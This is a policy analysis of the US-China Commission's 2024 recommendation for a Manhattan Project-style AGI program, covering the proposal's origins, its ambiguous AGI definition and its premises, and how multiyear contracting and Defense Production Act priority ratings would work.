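# The 2024 US–China Commission Recommendation for a Manhattan Project for AGI

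## The commission, its 2024 report and the origin of the proposal

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a bipartisan body that advises the US Congress on how economic ties with China affect American security. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across all cognitive domains. The proposal also asked Congress to let federal agencies sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and to have the secretary of defense give AI supplies top priority among government-backed orders.

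The case for the proposal depends on four claims: that China was racing to AGI, that whoever reached it first would gain lasting power, that the United States could control AGI once it had acquired it, and that a federal program would bring AGI sooner.

The wartime Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. The US Army ran it from 1942, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Reuters reporter Anna Tong described the project as a large-scale collaboration between the government and the private sector. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee grew out of the project and now does research on AI, as The Washington Times (2024) noted in its story on the commission's report.

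### An adviser to Congress

Congress created the commission on October 30, 2000, through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2001, the annual law that sets defense policy. Congress had recently granted China permanent normal trade relations, which cleared the way for China to join the World Trade Organization. This ended the yearly debates over China's trading status, which members had used to air complaints about human rights, trade practices and security. Randall Schriver, a commissioner and former assistant secretary of defense, recalled in Texas National Security Review's *25 Years of the US-China Commission* (2026) that Congress distrusted both China and the US administration and wanted someone to keep watch. The hawks of those early years worried mostly about human rights, religious freedom and labor, and security hawks came later, as China's armed forces grew.

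The commission has twelve seats. Each party's leader in each chamber of Congress fills three, which gives six Republicans and six Democrats. Leaders need little more than a letter to appoint someone. The Congressional Record's *Communication from the Democratic Leader* (2024) reproduces the February 5, 2024 letter to the speaker in which Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, appoints Jonathan Stivers.

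The commission is part of the legislative branch. It can hold hearings, commission research and send Congress recommendations, but it cannot pass a law, fund a program or give an order to a federal agency. Any influence its advice has comes largely from agreement between the parties. Michael Kuiken, who drew on the commission's work as a Senate aide before he joined it, called this agreement its "secret sauce" on the same panel as Schriver, because a senator can present an idea on the floor as one that twelve appointees of all four leaders have endorsed. In *The China Commission's Report*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, Kuiken credited the commission with the idea behind the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies.

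### How the 2024 report came about

For the 2024 report, the commissioners held six public hearings and heard 59 expert witnesses. They also received classified and unclassified briefings, traveled to Taiwan and Japan, and visited three US military commands. One hearing covered emerging technologies, and the other five covered unsafe consumer goods, China's ability to keep US forces at a distance, the Middle East, economic strategy, and Chinese stockpiling for a conflict. According to the letter to Congress in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), all twelve members voted to approve the report, which is current as of October 11, 2024. The commission published it on November 19, two weeks after the presidential election.

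The report has 32 recommendations, and the commissioners voted to mark ten as key. The AGI proposal is first on the list of ten. Kuiken has since called it the commission's number one recommendation, although the letter does not rank the ten.

The chairman did not mention the AGI proposal when she opened the release event. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, said the year's technology recommendations addressed export controls, controls on imported communications technology, reviews of American investment abroad, and coordination with partners. The omission is odd because a crash program for AGI was at the top of the list of recommendations. But Cleveland covered the economic findings and left security to her vice chair, Reva Price, so the omission may reflect only how they divided the presentation.

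The unanimous vote covered the whole report of nearly 800 pages. It therefore does not show how strongly each of the twelve commissioners felt about AGI, or whether some of them accepted the proposal in exchange for agreement on other things.

### The February hearing

The commission's hearing closest in subject to the AGI proposal was its first of 2024, held on February 1. Commissioners Jacob Helberg and Michael Wessel chaired it. According to USCC's agenda, nine witnesses spoke on three panels. The first panel covered the risks of Chinese information technology in the United States. The second was the main panel on AI, and covered China's "race to transform its military" through AI and quantum technology. Its witnesses were Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Edward Parker of the RAND Corporation, a research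 organization. The third panel covered China's progress in commercial uses of emerging technologies.

Helberg's opening statement in the USCC transcript *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) contains much of the reasoning he later used for the AGI proposal. He asked his listeners to think of AI as "a factory for intelligence", a system that could find a weakness in software, locate tanks in a satellite image or anticipate an enemy's next move. He then argued that because China has about four times as many people as the United States, merely matching American technology and productivity could give it four times the American economy and perhaps four times the military. He concluded that parity would be a defeat and that American policy should aim at dominance.

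That argument does not by itself lead to a Manhattan Project, and Helberg's statement did not mention AGI or ask for a government program to build it. He called for the video app TikTok to be separated from its Chinese parent company or banned, and for a general rethink of the technology trade with China. Wessel discussed communications equipment, drug manufacturing, farm inputs and batteries, and hoped that the year's hearings would yield recommendations for Congress.

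The hearing transcript lists seven commissioners, but twelve voted on the report in the autumn. The five who joined in between included Kuiken and Cliff Sims. Axios' *Cliff Sims, Trumpworld China hawk, named to U.S.-China commission* (2024) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson appointed Sims four days after the hearing. Their arrival matters because Kuiken has since said where the AGI proposal came from, and his account is about commissioners rather than witnesses.

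### Kuiken, Helberg and Sims

Kuiken gave the first part of this account in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Asked whether the progress of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the matter more urgent, he recalled what he had told his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table". He had said they should assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and should not count on the intelligence agencies to warn them that China had pulled ahead. The United States therefore had to act decisively and start a large project. He gave the second part in the ChinaTalk interview, where he said that Sims and Helberg had worked on the recommendation with him. He did not credit a witness, a hearing or an outside author in either interview.

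This is the best available evidence on the origin, though it is one participant's recollection, and he had reason to be pleased that he was early. It also fits what outside readers noticed in the text. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thought the passage looked like an insertion. In Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, he pointed out that its style differed from the rest and that, as far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report, even though its third chapter covers AI competition with China in detail. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, likewise found AGI only in the passages that recommend racing to build it.

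Ball tentatively concluded from this that some or all of the people who wrote the report had included the proposal as a "trial balloon", to make the idea respectable and gauge public reaction. Kuiken's account supports the first part of that guess, since a few commissioners did propose the idea, but the motive remains Ball's conjecture. Leland Miller, another of the twelve commissioners, told ChinaTalk that commissioners drive the agenda and that staff push back when a claim lacks evidence. The published report shows no sign that staff pushed back on this proposal.

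Kuiken had worked in the Senate for nearly 23 years. He was on the staff of the Armed Services Committee for more than a decade and then became national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, who later appointed him to the commission. His biography, posted in May 2024 (USCC 2024), credits him with leading the campaign to pass the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip production and research, and with a key role in the Senate's AI Insight Forums, a bipartisan series of meetings on AI. It also lists a visiting fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, and describes him as exploring opportunities in the private sector. A later profile, Stanford University's *Michael Kuiken*, also lists a seat on an advisory council of Anthropic, the AI company, and a role as adviser to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology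 policy group. Kuiken had become the commission's vice chair by then, so the profile doesn't show whether he held these roles when he voted in 2024.

Kevin McCarthy, then leader of the House Republicans, appointed Helberg to the commission in 2022. Helberg came from the technology industry. USCC's *Jacob Helberg*, his official biography, lists four years at Google, where he led internal policy work against foreign interference, and an adjunct fellowship at CNAS. While on the commission, he was also senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the Pentagon. He founded the Hill & Valley Forum, a coalition of Silicon Valley executives and lawmakers, according to Milken Institute's *Jacob Helberg*. In the spring of 2024 he was organizing a Washington conference and private dinner for more than 100 technology chiefs and investors. NYU's *A.I. Leaders Press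 Advantage With Congress as China Tensions Rise* (2024) describes the purpose as "drumming up more hawkishness" about China's progress in AI.

The AGI proposal would send federal money to leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, so Helberg's finances are relevant when weighing his case for it. Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025) reported that, after joining the Trump administration as an under secretary of state, he declared he would keep stakes in dozens of companies, including OpenAI and the defense firm Anduril. That filing dates from May 2025, six months after the commission's report, and does not establish what he owned when he voted. His post at Palantir was publicly known, and Reuters mentioned it next to his remarks on the day the report was released. These interests are not evidence that he made his case in bad faith, and eleven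 other commissioners also voted for the report.

Helberg and Kuiken defended the proposal on somewhat different grounds. *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) reports Helberg's claims that "China is racing towards AGI" and that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Kuiken's advice to his colleagues assumed only that China might be further along than Americans knew, and that coming second would be very damaging. According to The Washington Times, he warned at a hearing on the report of "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if the Chinese government reached AGI first. Evidence that China had no AGI program would therefore badly weaken Helberg's argument, but would weaken Kuiken's less.

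### Earlier calls in 2024

The comparison with the Manhattan Project predates the commission's 2024 report. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on security at AI laboratories, people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and Leopold Aschenbrenner brought the idea into the mainstream.

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, he described how scientists and the government were slowly persuaded to pursue the atomic bomb. In his account, the physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb was possible, but other scientists dismissed the danger as remote and mocked his appeals for secrecy until experimental results changed their minds. Once most of them believed that a bomb was close, the government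 felt it had to act. Aschenbrenner expected AI to follow the same course. As models improved, scientists, executives and officials would come to agree that AGI was near, and a government project would follow. His chapter was largely a forecast, whereas the commissioners wanted Congress to start without waiting for that agreement.

No document or statement by a commissioner connects Aschenbrenner's essays to the proposal, though the dates make an influence possible. Kuiken had joined the commission by May, the essays came out in June, and the commission's text ran to October. Some online commenters thought the essays had probably influenced the commission. Ball mentioned the essays too, but only because Aschenbrenner had offered a better reason than the commission for the comparison with the Manhattan Project: AGI might need data centers costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion, a scale that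 suits a national project.

A second possible source is the Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024), published in July. It described a draft executive order that allies of Donald Trump, then a candidate, were preparing for a second term. The order would have launched a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology, required an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and created industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. The article described several projects and did not mention AGI, whereas the commission recommended a single program to develop AGI.

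The one link between the draft and the commission is the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials. A person familiar with the matter told the Post that employees of the institute had been involved in the draft, and Sims was a senior fellow there, according to his biography on the commission's website. The institute denied that the document was its official position, and the Post's story mentions neither Sims nor the commission. Because an institute of that kind has many fellows, a shared employer is weak evidence that the idea passed from one text to the other. Kuiken, who says that he proposed the idea, was appointed to the commission by the Democratic leader of the Senate.

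## What the commission meant by AGI and by a Manhattan Project-like program

The AGI proposal is about 130 words long. It asks for a program, multiyear contracts and a priority rating, which the commissioners called a "DX Rating". Its only other content is a one-sentence definition of AGI. The wording is the same in the USCC's executive summary and in the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024).

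### Two thresholds in one definition

The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different thresholds, because a system could match people in every kind of mental work without beating the best person alive at every task. Lovely noticed the problem the day the report came out, and wrote that it was unclear what achieving AGI under this definition would mean.

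Suppose a company builds a system that does as well as the median professional in every field, including drafting contracts, reading X-rays, writing software and doing physics. If the standard is an ordinary working professional, the system reaches the human-level threshold. But the best contract lawyers and physicists would still outdo it, so it misses the superhuman threshold. The company and a critic could then use the same definition to argue opposite conclusions about whether the program had succeeded, and Congress would have no way to decide between them.

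Taken literally, the definition requires both halves, so AI would have to meet the stricter second one and beat the top human specialists "at every task". The commission would then have been asking for what researchers usually call superintelligence, AI that is well beyond the best humans. Two other readings might bring the halves closer together. If "human capabilities" means the best that any human can do, the halves differ only in whether AI must equal the top specialist or beat her. Or the commissioners may have meant the second half as a prediction, since a machine with professional skill in every field would have more breadth than any one person. But that breadth wouldn't make it better than a specialist at any single task, as "at every task" requires. However, the words "generally defined" suggest a lower standard than superintelligence, because in common usage AGI mostly means human-level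 ability.

The Washington Times (2024) and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, both quoted the commission as saying that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds. The posted text says "surpass", so the commission probably corrected an early version. With either word, AGI would have to be more capable than the best humans.

Even a single clear threshold would need a test, and the commission did not name the tasks, the people to compare the system with, or anyone to judge the result. In its technology chapter, it quotes the view that assessing AI models "is an art, not a science" and cites analysts who call benchmarks a moving target. That passage is about whether Chinese chatbots were as good as American ones, which is much easier to judge than whether a machine outperforms everyone at everything.

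Progress since then has not made the definition easier to apply. *Two Loops*, a commission staff paper from March 2026 (Luong 2026), reports that systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek reached gold-medal level on questions from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It also describes models that edit many files, run the code and fix what fails during long software tasks. These results are good evidence about mathematics and programming, but they cannot show that a system has reached either threshold, because both cover every domain and one clear weakness is enough to fail. Someone who believes AGI has arrived can cite the range of professional work that AI does and apply the human-level threshold, while someone who disputes this can apply the superhuman threshold and needs only one task at which an expert still does better.

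Sixteen months after the report, Luong repeated both halves of the 2024 definition. She described the leading American laboratories as "betting" that superior hardware will bring transformative capabilities, which suggests that they do not yet have those capabilities.

### "Racing to and acquiring"

The commissioners wanted a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability, but Luong gives a reason to doubt that China was pursuing the same goal. Chinese documents use the term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" to mean broadly capable AI, without equating such systems with human intelligence. She associates the term with aims such as raising factory productivity and fitting models to particular industries. Both governments could therefore say they were pursuing "AGI" while building different things.

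"Acquiring" is ambiguous in another way. In defense contracting, "acquisition" ordinarily means buying, and officials call what they buy a "capability." Kuiken, a former Armed Services Committee aide, would have known this usage well. But a government can also acquire a technology by developing it, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. The phrase also doesn't specify whether the US government or an American company would hold the AGI.

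The clause on contracts adds another goal, "U.S. AGI leadership". A country can lead in a technology that its government doesn't own, as the United States does in cloud computing. A program to keep the lead would also have to continue for as long as China kept competing, rather than close once it had acquired AGI.

### What the commission left open

The commission gave no budget and named no agency to run the program. It did not specify whether the work would be secret, who would own the resulting system, what safety conditions the system would have to meet, or when the program should finish.

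The commissioners did not specify a budget, writing only "associated funding", and Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted the lack of specific funding plans when the report came out. The size of the program matters because private spending is already so large. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google put at least $350 billion into AI capital spending in 2025. The proposal could describe a program of $1 billion or $100 billion, but $1 billion would add less than a third of one percent to what those four companies spent that year.

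Secrecy and ownership are connected. The Manhattan Project was secret, and the government owned what it produced. AI companies sell their best models to the public and use some of the revenue to develop the next ones. A secret program would have to keep its best systems off the market and compensate the companies for lost sales, or build separate systems that nobody else could use. An open program would let the companies sell to anyone the law allows, but foreign competitors could study the products. The commissioners did not choose between a secret program and an open one.

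The commission was often more specific than this. In the same list of ten key recommendations, it asked for an export-control task force that would report to the national security adviser, have "its own budget and staff", and include people from five named departments. It also wanted the Commerce Department to give Congress the details of certain export licenses within 30 days of granting them. For quantum technology, it assigned a supply-chain roadmap to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and its 2025 recommendations included a national Quantum First goal for 2030, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. In the AGI proposal, the only official with a task is the secretary of defense, who would assign the priority rating.

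Committee politics may explain some of this. In its 2025 report the commission proposed a new body to handle sanctions and export controls, and Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the commissioners were "silent" on where in the government it should go because several congressional committees had a stake in the subject. An AGI program would raise the same problem, since the armed services, energy, commerce and intelligence committees could all claim it. But Kuiken was talking about a different proposal, and a wish to avoid disputes over jurisdiction would not explain why the commission left out a deadline or a definition of success.

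### How Kuiken and Schriver filled the gaps

In February 2025 Axios asked Kuiken and Randall Schriver, by then the commission's vice chair, what the project would entail. Kuiken answered that "it has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". Kuiken thus had a method in mind, but he left the agency, price and terms to whoever would write the contracts.

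He then compared the project to the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project, which he described as "all contracts with industry". This is partly true. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, both under contract. But the Army directed the work, and the government owned the plants and the bombs. For Apollo, private manufacturers built the rockets and spacecraft, while NASA, a civilian agency, ran the program in public and worked to President Kennedy's deadline of landing on the Moon by the end of the 1960s.

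Lovely relayed a comment from the social network X that the commission's decision not to call for an "Apollo Project" was telling. The name "Manhattan Project" does suggest a weapon and secrecy. But Kuiken referred to the two programs interchangeably, so he was probably thinking more of their scale and urgency than of their organization. Each program also had a single agency in charge, which the AGI proposal lacks. And the government was the only customer for plutonium bombs and Moon rockets at the time, whereas AI companies already have customers, investors and plans of their own. Federal contracts would have to compete with the companies' other business.

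Axios also asked whether humans might lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" and said he would "rather have the United States government with this capability" than the Chinese government. He pictured the government holding the AGI, but a contract with a company would not by itself give it that. The government would need to own the system, have exclusive use of it, or at least have a right to use it that the company could not withdraw, all of which go well beyond an ordinary software license.

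Schriver answered the question about regulation. He didn't think the Trump administration was "completely allergic to regulations" in a field like this, and he worried more about complacency while China moved ahead. He added nothing about how the program would work.

### A laboratory, a consortium or a set of purchases

The term "Manhattan Project-like" could describe three different programs. In a state laboratory, the government would hire the scientists, own the computers and keep the finished system, much as it did with the bomb. In a government-funded consortium, the government would pay companies and universities to pool their researchers and chips and build one system, under an agreement about who owns it. The government could also sign large contracts with several competing private companies for data-center capacity, models and services. Each company would keep its own staff and,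 unless the contract provided otherwise, its own model.

The recommendation's text best fits a program of large purchases. The only power the commissioners asked Congress to grant is contracting authority, and the only recipients of money they named are "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". They did not mention a site, a government research staff or a merger of company teams. The priority rating would go to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", a phrase that covers supplies across a whole industry. Kuiken's explanation to Axios supports this reading.

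The commission could also have meant a consortium. "Others" could include universities and the national laboratories, and the commissioners wrote of "this project" in the singular, which suggests one effort. The text gives the least support for a state laboratory, since Congress would have to add nearly every feature of one. A state laboratory would also fit poorly with the rest of the technology chapter, where the commission lists "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system" among China's problems.

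The proposal is therefore less radical than its name suggests. It would give public money to companies that were already trying to build AGI, along with priority in getting parts. The contract terms, which the commissioners left to others, would determine whether the government got an AGI of its own.

### Five premises

The commission did not set out step by step why Congress should want such a program. Besides the four claims about China, lasting power, control and speed, the case depends on a more basic one, that AGI is attainable soon. In order, the five premises are:

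1. AGI is attainable soon.
2. China is close to AGI and trying to build it.
3. Being first to AGI gives lasting power.
4. Whoever holds AGI can control it.
5. A federal program would get there faster than the companies would on their own.

The case for a crash program depends to some degree on all of these assumptions. For example, there is less reason to hurry if China is not trying to build AGI, and building it first may not be an advantage if nobody can control it.

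The commissioners discussed the premise that AGI is attainable soon less than any of their other premises. The program would make sense only if AGI arrived within a fairly narrow window. If AGI is 30 years away, Congress would be committing money to companies and chips that will be obsolete long before it arrives, but if it is one year away, the companies will probably have built it before an agency signs the first contract. The Manhattan Project took about three years from the Army's takeover to the first bombs, and an AGI program would first need a law and an appropriation.

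The report contains no argument that AGI will arrive within this window. Only the recommendation mentions AGI, and it includes no forecast. The technology chapter discusses the stakes of AI at length, but it concerns ordinary AI. The commission cites a McKinsey estimate that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the global economy, about 4 percent of world output. That would be a small gain from machines that surpass the best humans at every task. Lovely mentions forecasters who think AGI could more than double output per person in a single year.

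It is also hard to assume that the commission did a technical analysis and left it out. Lovely found basic errors in the report, including references to a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a sentence that calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These errors give readers less reason to trust a claim the report doesn't defend, though they don't show that AGI was far off.

The commissioners had material they could have used to make the case. In September 2024, a month before the report's cutoff date, OpenAI released models that it claimed could reason like doctoral students in biology, chemistry and physics. The Washington Times story on the proposal reported this claim, along with skeptics' view that such statements were marketing hype. MeriTalk called AGI "theoretical". Experts disagreed, and the commission could have described the disagreement and explained which side it found more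 convincing.

Kuiken did not give a date in his later comments either. He told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", which describes what companies want to build. In the ChinaTalk interview, the host Jordan Schneider described the commission's work in general as concerned with challenges two to five years out, or late 2026 to late 2029 if counted from November 2024. Neither commissioner in the interview applied that range to AGI.

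Kuiken could reply that Congress does not need a date. Governments prepare for wars and epidemics that may never come, and he had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them. This is a reasonable approach to a large danger, but it requires at least a rough estimate of how likely the danger is and what the precaution costs, and the report contains neither.

By 2026, events had given better grounds than the 2024 report did for the premise that broadly human-level systems could come within a few years, though they did not fix a date for AGI. Luong writes that American and Chinese laboratories released models in 2025 that regularly set new records for performance or efficiency. She also finds diminishing returns from size alone, as each generation needs more and more computing power for a modest gain. OpenAI described GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as its last model to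 rely mainly on scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Companies kept improving their systems through better designs and training that teaches models to reason in steps.

How soon AGI will arrive also depends on which half of the definition one uses. Systems that match ordinary professionals should come sooner than systems that beat every expert at every task, so the premise about timing is easier to defend with the human-level threshold. The premise about lasting power depends more on the superhuman threshold, because a country is less likely to gain a permanent advantage from machines that work about as well as the professionals it already employs. Since the commission's definition includes both thresholds, a reader can easily switch from one to the other when moving from the first premise to the second.

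## How contracts and priority ratings would speed up AI development

The AGI proposal assumes that a federal program would reach AGI sooner than companies would on their own. The commissioners asked for two powers that might speed up development. Multiyear contracts could persuade companies to build data centers they would otherwise consider too risky. A DX priority rating would put the companies' orders for scarce equipment ahead of other customers' orders.

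### Why agencies usually commit for one year

Agencies pay for most of their contracts with money that Congress appropriates each year, and the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money before Congress appropriates it. An agency that wants a service for five years therefore usually signs for one year and adds options for four more. The options bind only the supplier. The agency can decline to renew if, for example, Congress cuts its budget, and it owes nothing for the years it did not order.

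Multiyear contracting authority is an exception to this practice. Federal law lets the Defense Department sign a single contract for up to five years of purchases and gives civilian agencies a similar power. The later years still depend on appropriations, but the agency agrees to pay a penalty if it cancels them. The contract caps this penalty at a cancellation ceiling, which covers costs that the supplier paid at the start and planned to recover over the whole contract, such as tooling and engineering. The ceiling usually falls each year as payments come in. A civilian agency that doesn't fund the whole contract at the start must set aside money for the first year and for the estimated cost of canceling. The Defense Department can leave part of the ceiling unfunded, but it must notify Congress when the sum is large.

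To sign a multiyear contract for goods, the Defense Department must expect significant savings, a steady need and a stable design without excessive technical risk. Multiyear contracts above $500 million also need specific approval from Congress. These conditions suit submarines and aircraft, which the military buys in much the same form for years, but they are a poor fit for AI. A chip that leads the market when a contract starts may be obsolete before it ends, and nobody has a stable design for AGI.

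The commissioners asked for "broad" authority but did not define the word. It could mean that any agency may use the power, that it covers computing services and buildings as well as hardware, or that the tests for savings and stable design no longer apply. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Congress made multiyear contracts for munitions easier to sign, and military bases can already buy energy on contracts of up to 30 years. With a similar power for data centers, an agency could reserve computing capacity before anyone built it and choose the chips later.

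The authority is of little use without money, so the commissioners also asked for "associated funding". In September 2026, for example, Congress had not finished its spending bills for the new fiscal year, so it passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly holds agencies at the previous year's funding. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that agencies cannot use the money to start projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026. *Division A*, a Senate Appropriations Committee staff summary of the law, adds that the Defense Department cannot use stopgap money to enter multiyear contracts unless the law makes an exception. An AGI program due to start that October would therefore have needed an exception, even if the Pentagon already had broad contracting authority.

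### A data center on a one-year or a five-year contract

The length of a contract can change a supplier's decision. Suppose, using invented numbers and ignoring interest, that a company can build a data center for $1 billion. A federal agency would pay $300 million a year to use it, and running it would cost $50 million a year, leaving the company $250 million a year. If the agency stayed for five years, the company would have $1.25 billion after running costs, which is $250 million more than it spent on construction.

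If the contract lasts only one year, the agency might leave when it ends. The company would have cleared $250 million by then and could perhaps sell the building and used chips for $400 million, so it would lose $350 million. If the agency will either leave after one year or stay for all five, the company should build only if it thinks the chance that the agency stays is better than about 58 percent. It could protect itself by charging $650 million for the first year, more than twice the original price.

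A five-year contract with a $350 million cancellation ceiling after the first year removes the risk, because the penalty covers the company's loss if the agency cancels. By the end of the second year the company has cleared $500 million, and if the building and chips would sell for $250 million, the ceiling can fall to $250 million. The agency gets the lower price, and the company can show its lenders that it will recover its costs.

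But suppose a commercial customer is ready to take over the data center for $280 million a year if the agency leaves. The company would clear $230 million in each of the four remaining years and finish with a profit of $170 million. It would build even with a one-year contract, so the longer commitment would not add a data center. Multiyear contracts therefore speed up construction mainly when companies doubt that anyone else will want the capacity.

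### How a priority rating works

The DX rating comes from Title I of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I allows the president to require businesses to accept federal contracts and give them priority, while Title III allows him to expand production through loans, purchases and subsidies. A rating only changes the order in which suppliers fill orders, so the buyer still has to find the money, although MeriTalk described a DX rating as giving AI programs "top funding and resources".

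The Commerce Department runs the rating system, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS). Under *Subpart 11.6* of the government's purchasing rules, orders rated DO take preference over unrated orders, and orders rated DX take preference over both. Orders with the same rating have equal priority. According to a guide for industry posted by NDIA, a defense trade association, the vast majority of Defense Department contracts carry a DO rating, while very few programs receive a DX rating from the secretary of defense, the official the commissioners named.

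Programs that have held DX ratings include the Polaris submarine missile and the Apollo program, which received its rating from President Kennedy in 1962. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave one to the mine-resistant trucks that protected American troops from roadside bombs in Iraq. Each of these programs had a definite product, so it was fairly easy to tell which orders qualified.

A rated order must include the rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the DPAS rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) requires suppliers to accept these orders, with some exceptions. For example, a supplier may turn down a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, or an order for something it doesn't supply. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must refuse that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It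 cannot charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order.

Under eCFR's *Extension of priority ratings*, a company with a rated order must pass the rating on to its suppliers when it buys what it needs to fill the order, and those suppliers must do the same with theirs. A DX order for a data center's electrical equipment can therefore change the schedule of a steel mill that has never dealt with the Defense Department. If officials raise an existing order from DO to DX, eCFR's *Changes or cancellations of priority ratings and rated orders* requires the supplier to apply the higher priority from the day it receives the change.

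### One transformer maker and three orders

Transformers convert electricity from one voltage to another, and a large data center cannot run without them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a factory can finish ten large transformers by December 1. In January an electric utility orders five, with no rating. In March a naval shipyard orders four with a DO rating. The factory can fill both orders and make one more transformer. In May a company building a data center for the AGI program orders eight with a DX rating. All three customers want delivery on December 1, but the factory can make only ten of the 17 transformers ordered.

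| Customer | Rating | Ordered | Delivered by December 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data center | DX | 8 | 8 |
| Naval shipyard | DO | 4 | 2 |
| Electric utility | None | 5 | 0 |

The AI company gets its full order even though it ordered last, while the shipyard gets half of its order and the utility has to wait. The factory still makes only ten transformers, so the rating speeds up the data center by delaying the other customers. It could even delay the data center. If the utility wanted its transformers for the substation that will power the new building, the building could be finished on time but have no electricity.

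Now suppose the shipyard's order also has a DX rating. When orders have equal priority, the factory must fill the one with the earlier delivery date first, or if the dates are the same, the one it received first. The shipyard ordered before the AI company, so it gets all four of its transformers. The factory must offer the AI company six by December 1 and two later.

If the utility also has a DX rating, it gets five transformers, the shipyard gets four and the AI company gets one. The result is the same as if there were no ratings and the factory had served its customers in the order they came.

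### Rating a whole industry

The commissioners wanted a DX rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DPAS ratings normally apply to orders for an approved program rather than to types of goods. Each program has a symbol, such as A1 for military aircraft or A7 for defense electronics and communications, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. One customer's order for a transformer can therefore be rated while another's order for the same transformer is not. Officials would have to decide whose AI orders qualified for the rating.

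Officials could limit the DX rating to contractors working on the federal program, much like the Apollo rating, and leave AI companies' other business unrated. Or they could extend it to every AI company's purchases of chips, memory, cooling equipment and generators. The AI industry now buys so much of this equipment that DX orders would fill most of many suppliers' schedules, and the rating would then do little to help those suppliers decide what to make first.

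During the Second World War, American military agencies gave the top rating to so many purchases that it stopped being a useful guide for factories. Officials created higher ratings, but agencies overused those too. The government eventually divided steel, copper and aluminum directly among the agencies that needed them. Officials still have a comparable power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set standards for allocating materials, services and facilities for national defense. If the government allocated AI chips, officials would have to decide how many each company and agency received, which is a much larger task than giving one project priority.

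The Defense Production Act could also limit how broad a rating can be. According to the Congressional Research Service, Title I requires the president to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires these findings for controlling the general distribution of a material among civilians, so officials can rate ordinary military orders without them. A rating that covered most purchases of AI chips would look much more like control of the civilian market, and a company whose orders were delayed could challenge it in court.

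AI orders would also go ahead of those for nearly every weapons program that needed the same electronics or electrical equipment, because most defense contracts carry only a DO rating. The commissioners had reason to worry about this, since their report has chapters on Taiwan and on China's efforts to keep American forces at a distance. A faster AI program might be worth some delays to ships and missiles, but the commission did not discuss the tradeoff in its proposal.

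### The Defense Production Act and AI companies

No AI item has been publicly reported to have a DX rating, although a classified program could hold one without an announcement. The government has used or threatened to use the Defense Production Act toward AI companies in other ways. In October 2023, President Biden used it to order developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

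In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep its products out of defense work. The dispute shows that priority powers could be used against the companies that the commissioners wanted to help. An AI model is arguably an "item in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", so an AI company could receive rated orders as well as place them, and might have to serve the government before its other customers. It is less clear whether the government could force a company to make a version of a model that it did not sell, because a supplier may refuse an order for something it doesn't supply.

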